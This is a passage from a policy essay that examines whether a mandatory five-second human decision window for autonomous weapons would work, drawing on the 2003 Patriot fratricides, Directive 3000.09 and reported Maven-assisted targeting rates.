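The proposed rule might not have applied, because ARI excludes the interception of incoming munitions and the Patriot system had identified the Tornado as an incoming missile. If the exclusion depends on the system's own classification, it also removes the wait when the system mistakes an aircraft for a missile. Congress could avoid this by limiting the exclusion to particular systems, or to places where friendly aircraft do not fly.

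The crew's minute was also a poor one for making a judgement. The Ministry of Defence lists several reasons:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world and were much too broad for the known threat from Iraq.
- The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms.
- Part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
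- The battery had not loaded one of the codes that identified friendly aircraft, and the Tornado's own identification equipment had probably lost power without warning its crew.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) summarises a US investigation that found the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement.

The crew also faced far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a count of 41,000 allied flights in the first 30 days, and nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have had to stop. Suppose a system detects all nine attacks but mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. It will raise 41 false alarms, so more than four in five of its alarms will be wrong. Operators could not work this out in the last few seconds, but if they know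 it before the shift, they have good reason to doubt an alarm.

### A second look that failed

After losing the Tornado, commanders tried to create a pause by keeping the Patriot launchers on standby, so that someone would have to make them ready before the system could fire. Hawley says they wanted a "second look" before each attack.

Days later, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers readied but did not intend to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as a launcher became available. The missile homed in on a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it.

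The officer had either forgotten how automatic mode worked or never known. More time would not necessarily have helped, because he did not realise that he was making the final decision. A compulsory wait needs a control that clearly means "attack", and the operator has to know what the machine will do when they use that control.

The time available to decide in this case also extended past the launch, because operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight. An army board thought the officer should have done so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considered this unfair because the crew had acted as the army had trained them to. Still, when people can recall or redirect a weapon, they have a second chance to prevent a mistake after firing, and a minimum time before firing does not protect that chance.

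### If the enemy does not wait

Armed forces may lose people by waiting. If two sides have similar weapons and only one has to wait five seconds, the other can fire first. ARI concedes that its rule would be a disadvantage if China or Russia used systems that attack at machine speed.

The risk added by a five-second wait depends on the target. An attack boat at 40 knots takes about four minutes to cover five kilometres, so waiting adds little risk for a ship unless the boat is about to fire. A drone flying at 40 metres per second covers 200 metres in five seconds, which may be its entire remaining distance to the target. Congress would have to specify whether a drone that explodes on impact is an aircraft, to which the wait applies, or a munition, which is excluded.

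Large attacks make the problem worse. Suppose 20 drones appear at once and one operator has to judge them all. If the operator takes five seconds on each in turn, the last decision comes after 100 seconds. If all 20 five-second delays run at the same time, the operator has an average of a quarter of a second per drone. The second arrangement would comply with the rule as ARI describes it, because each weapon still waits five seconds, but it leaves no time for judgement. A useful minimum would also have to cover how long the operator can spend on each drone.

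ARI replies that the exclusions and waivers cover the urgent cases, and that US forces already cope with communication delays. It also cites the Patriot and the naval air-defence system Aegis, both of which give supervisors a few seconds to intervene. These examples show that fast weapons can leave time for human supervision, but not that a five-second wait would be harmless, because ARI puts the existing windows in the "low single-digit seconds".

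A stricter rule can keep a defensive weapon from firing in time. After the F-18 incident, the US Air Force required Patriot units to get its permission before firing, even in self-defence. By luck, there were no more ballistic missiles to stop, but Hawley says the rule effectively took the Patriot out of the fight, because there is often too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile arrives.

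The objection is therefore a good reason for exclusions, but a weak argument against waiting when the target is a building or a parked vehicle. The waiver may be a greater danger to the proposal, because commanders who expect every battle against a capable enemy to be fast may waive the rule for a whole war. Congress would need to limit how long a waiver lasts and require a reason for each one.

### If people decide before the mission

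Another objection is that the moment before firing is the wrong time for judgement. A commander who spends an hour deciding which targets a weapon may attack, where and for how long can think much more carefully than an operator with five seconds. This prior authorisation can also work when a last-moment check cannot. ARI acknowledges that an enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its operator, and calls this the strongest military case for autonomy. Without that link, nobody could stop the weapon, however long it waited before firing.

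The Tornado case partly supports the objection. Most of the failures the board found happened before the aircraft appeared, when people wrote the criteria, trained the crew and planned the routes. Better decisions at those stages could have saved the aircraft without giving the crew more time.

ARI's best reply is that people cannot foresee how modern AI will fail. Older systems such as the Patriot follow rules that engineers can trace, whereas systems that learn from data can make mistakes with high confidence when conditions differ from their training. ARI gives the example of Maven, the US military's AI system for finding targets. Its image recognition had been trained on pictures of the Middle East and Afghanistan and was of little use in Ukraine until the developers added local images. An enemy can also cause errors deliberately. Researchers have stuck pieces of tape on a stop sign and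 made an image-recognition system mistake it for a speed limit sign.

A person could catch some of these mistakes within five seconds. Anyone who sees the sign will recognise it almost at once, and an operator looking at a clear picture might spot a school bus that the software had labelled as a missile launcher. To catch the mistakes on the destroyer, the officer would have to find out whether a signal and a picture belonged to the same boat, and whether the system had learned from boats of that type seen from that angle. At an average reading speed, she could read only about 20 words in five seconds, so she would need to know the system's weaknesses before the mission or have minutes to investigate.

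An earlier authorisation and a last-moment check therefore catch different mistakes. A commander can rule out whole areas and types of target in advance, and an operator can notice that a particular target has changed or is obviously wrong. The objection shows that five seconds should not be treated as sufficient, but a final check can still help where there is a working link.

### If nobody uses the time

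An operator can wait five seconds and then approve whatever the machine recommends. Hawley found that the US Army had trusted the Patriot naively and had not prepared its crews to supervise it. In his experience, officials could claim that a weapon was under human control when it had little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated.

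A compulsory wait could even make this worse. After a mistaken attack, the military could use the record to prove that the operator had the legal minimum time, blame the operator and leave the system unchanged. Designers might also treat the minimum as all the time an operator needs, as Boeing did with its three seconds.

*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air-defence systems by Bode and Tom Watts, gives some reason to expect this. It argues that decades of using such systems have gradually reduced meaningful human control over particular uses of force (Bode 2021). If people have come to accept a small role for the operator, they may come to accept five seconds as enough.

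ARI agrees that time alone does not produce judgement. It also wants better training, displays that show the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect operators to question the machine. But it argues that none of these can help if the weapon fires before the operator can think.

That argument is sound, but it supports any window long enough for some useful thought, so it doesn't justify choosing five seconds over four or fifteen. The military could also use it to test whether a particular window works. Trainers could insert false recommendations into realistic exercises and count how many the operators reject. If operators approve nearly all of them when given five seconds but reject most when given thirty, five is too short. If they approve nearly all of them however long they have, the problem lies in the training, the display or the orders.

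### What US rules require

The main US policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense, now called the Department of War, issued the current version in January 2023. The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action after someone activates them, from semi-autonomous weapons, which attack specific targets a person has selected.

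The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not define the phrase or specify a number of seconds. In ARI's view, an operator could meet this requirement by merely scanning a recommendation. The department can also change the directive without a vote in Congress, as ARI (2026) and two other groups pointed out in a June letter to the armed services committees.

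In the letter, the groups asked the committees to add a requirement to the annual defence bill that a person approve each target, with "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". They did not ask for five seconds or any other number, although ARI had proposed one two months earlier.

A requirement for "enough time" fits the evidence better than a single figure, because people need different amounts of time to judge a clear picture of a tank and an ambiguous radio signal. But if the law lets the military decide how much time is enough, it should also require tests with the people who will use each weapon. Otherwise, "enough time" may become as hard to enforce as "appropriate levels".

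The same questions apply to the revised targeting doctrine, the ordered update of Directive 3000.09, and bills such as the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. Requiring human approval establishes who must act, but a text sets a decision window only if it also specifies the window's length and the events that start and end it.

### A thousand targets in a day

People sometimes cite the speed of a military campaign as evidence that nobody had time to think. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war that began in February, an average of about one every 86 seconds.

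Many people can review targets at once, so each person may have spent more than 86 seconds on a target. If people work in shifts throughout the 24 hours and one person reviews each target, the average time per target is 86 seconds multiplied by the number of people working at any moment.

| Reviewers working at once | Average time available per target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes |
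| 50 | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| 200 | 4 hours 48 minutes |

If two people have to review each target, each has half as much time. If the military reviewed some targets before the 24 hours began, the time could be much longer. The time per target may also vary widely around the average, since reviewers might spend an hour on a few targets and seconds on the rest.

The rate therefore cannot show whether the reviews were careful. Investigators would need to know how many people reviewed the targets, when each person opened and closed each file, what information they saw and how many targets they rejected. They would also need to check whether that information was accurate. Newsweek describes a strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab that killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir,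 the company behind Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. A reviewer who saw only the outdated intelligence could have studied it for an hour without learning that the building was a school.

The five-second minimum would hardly have slowed such a campaign. One person spending five seconds on each target could approve 1,000 targets in 83 minutes.
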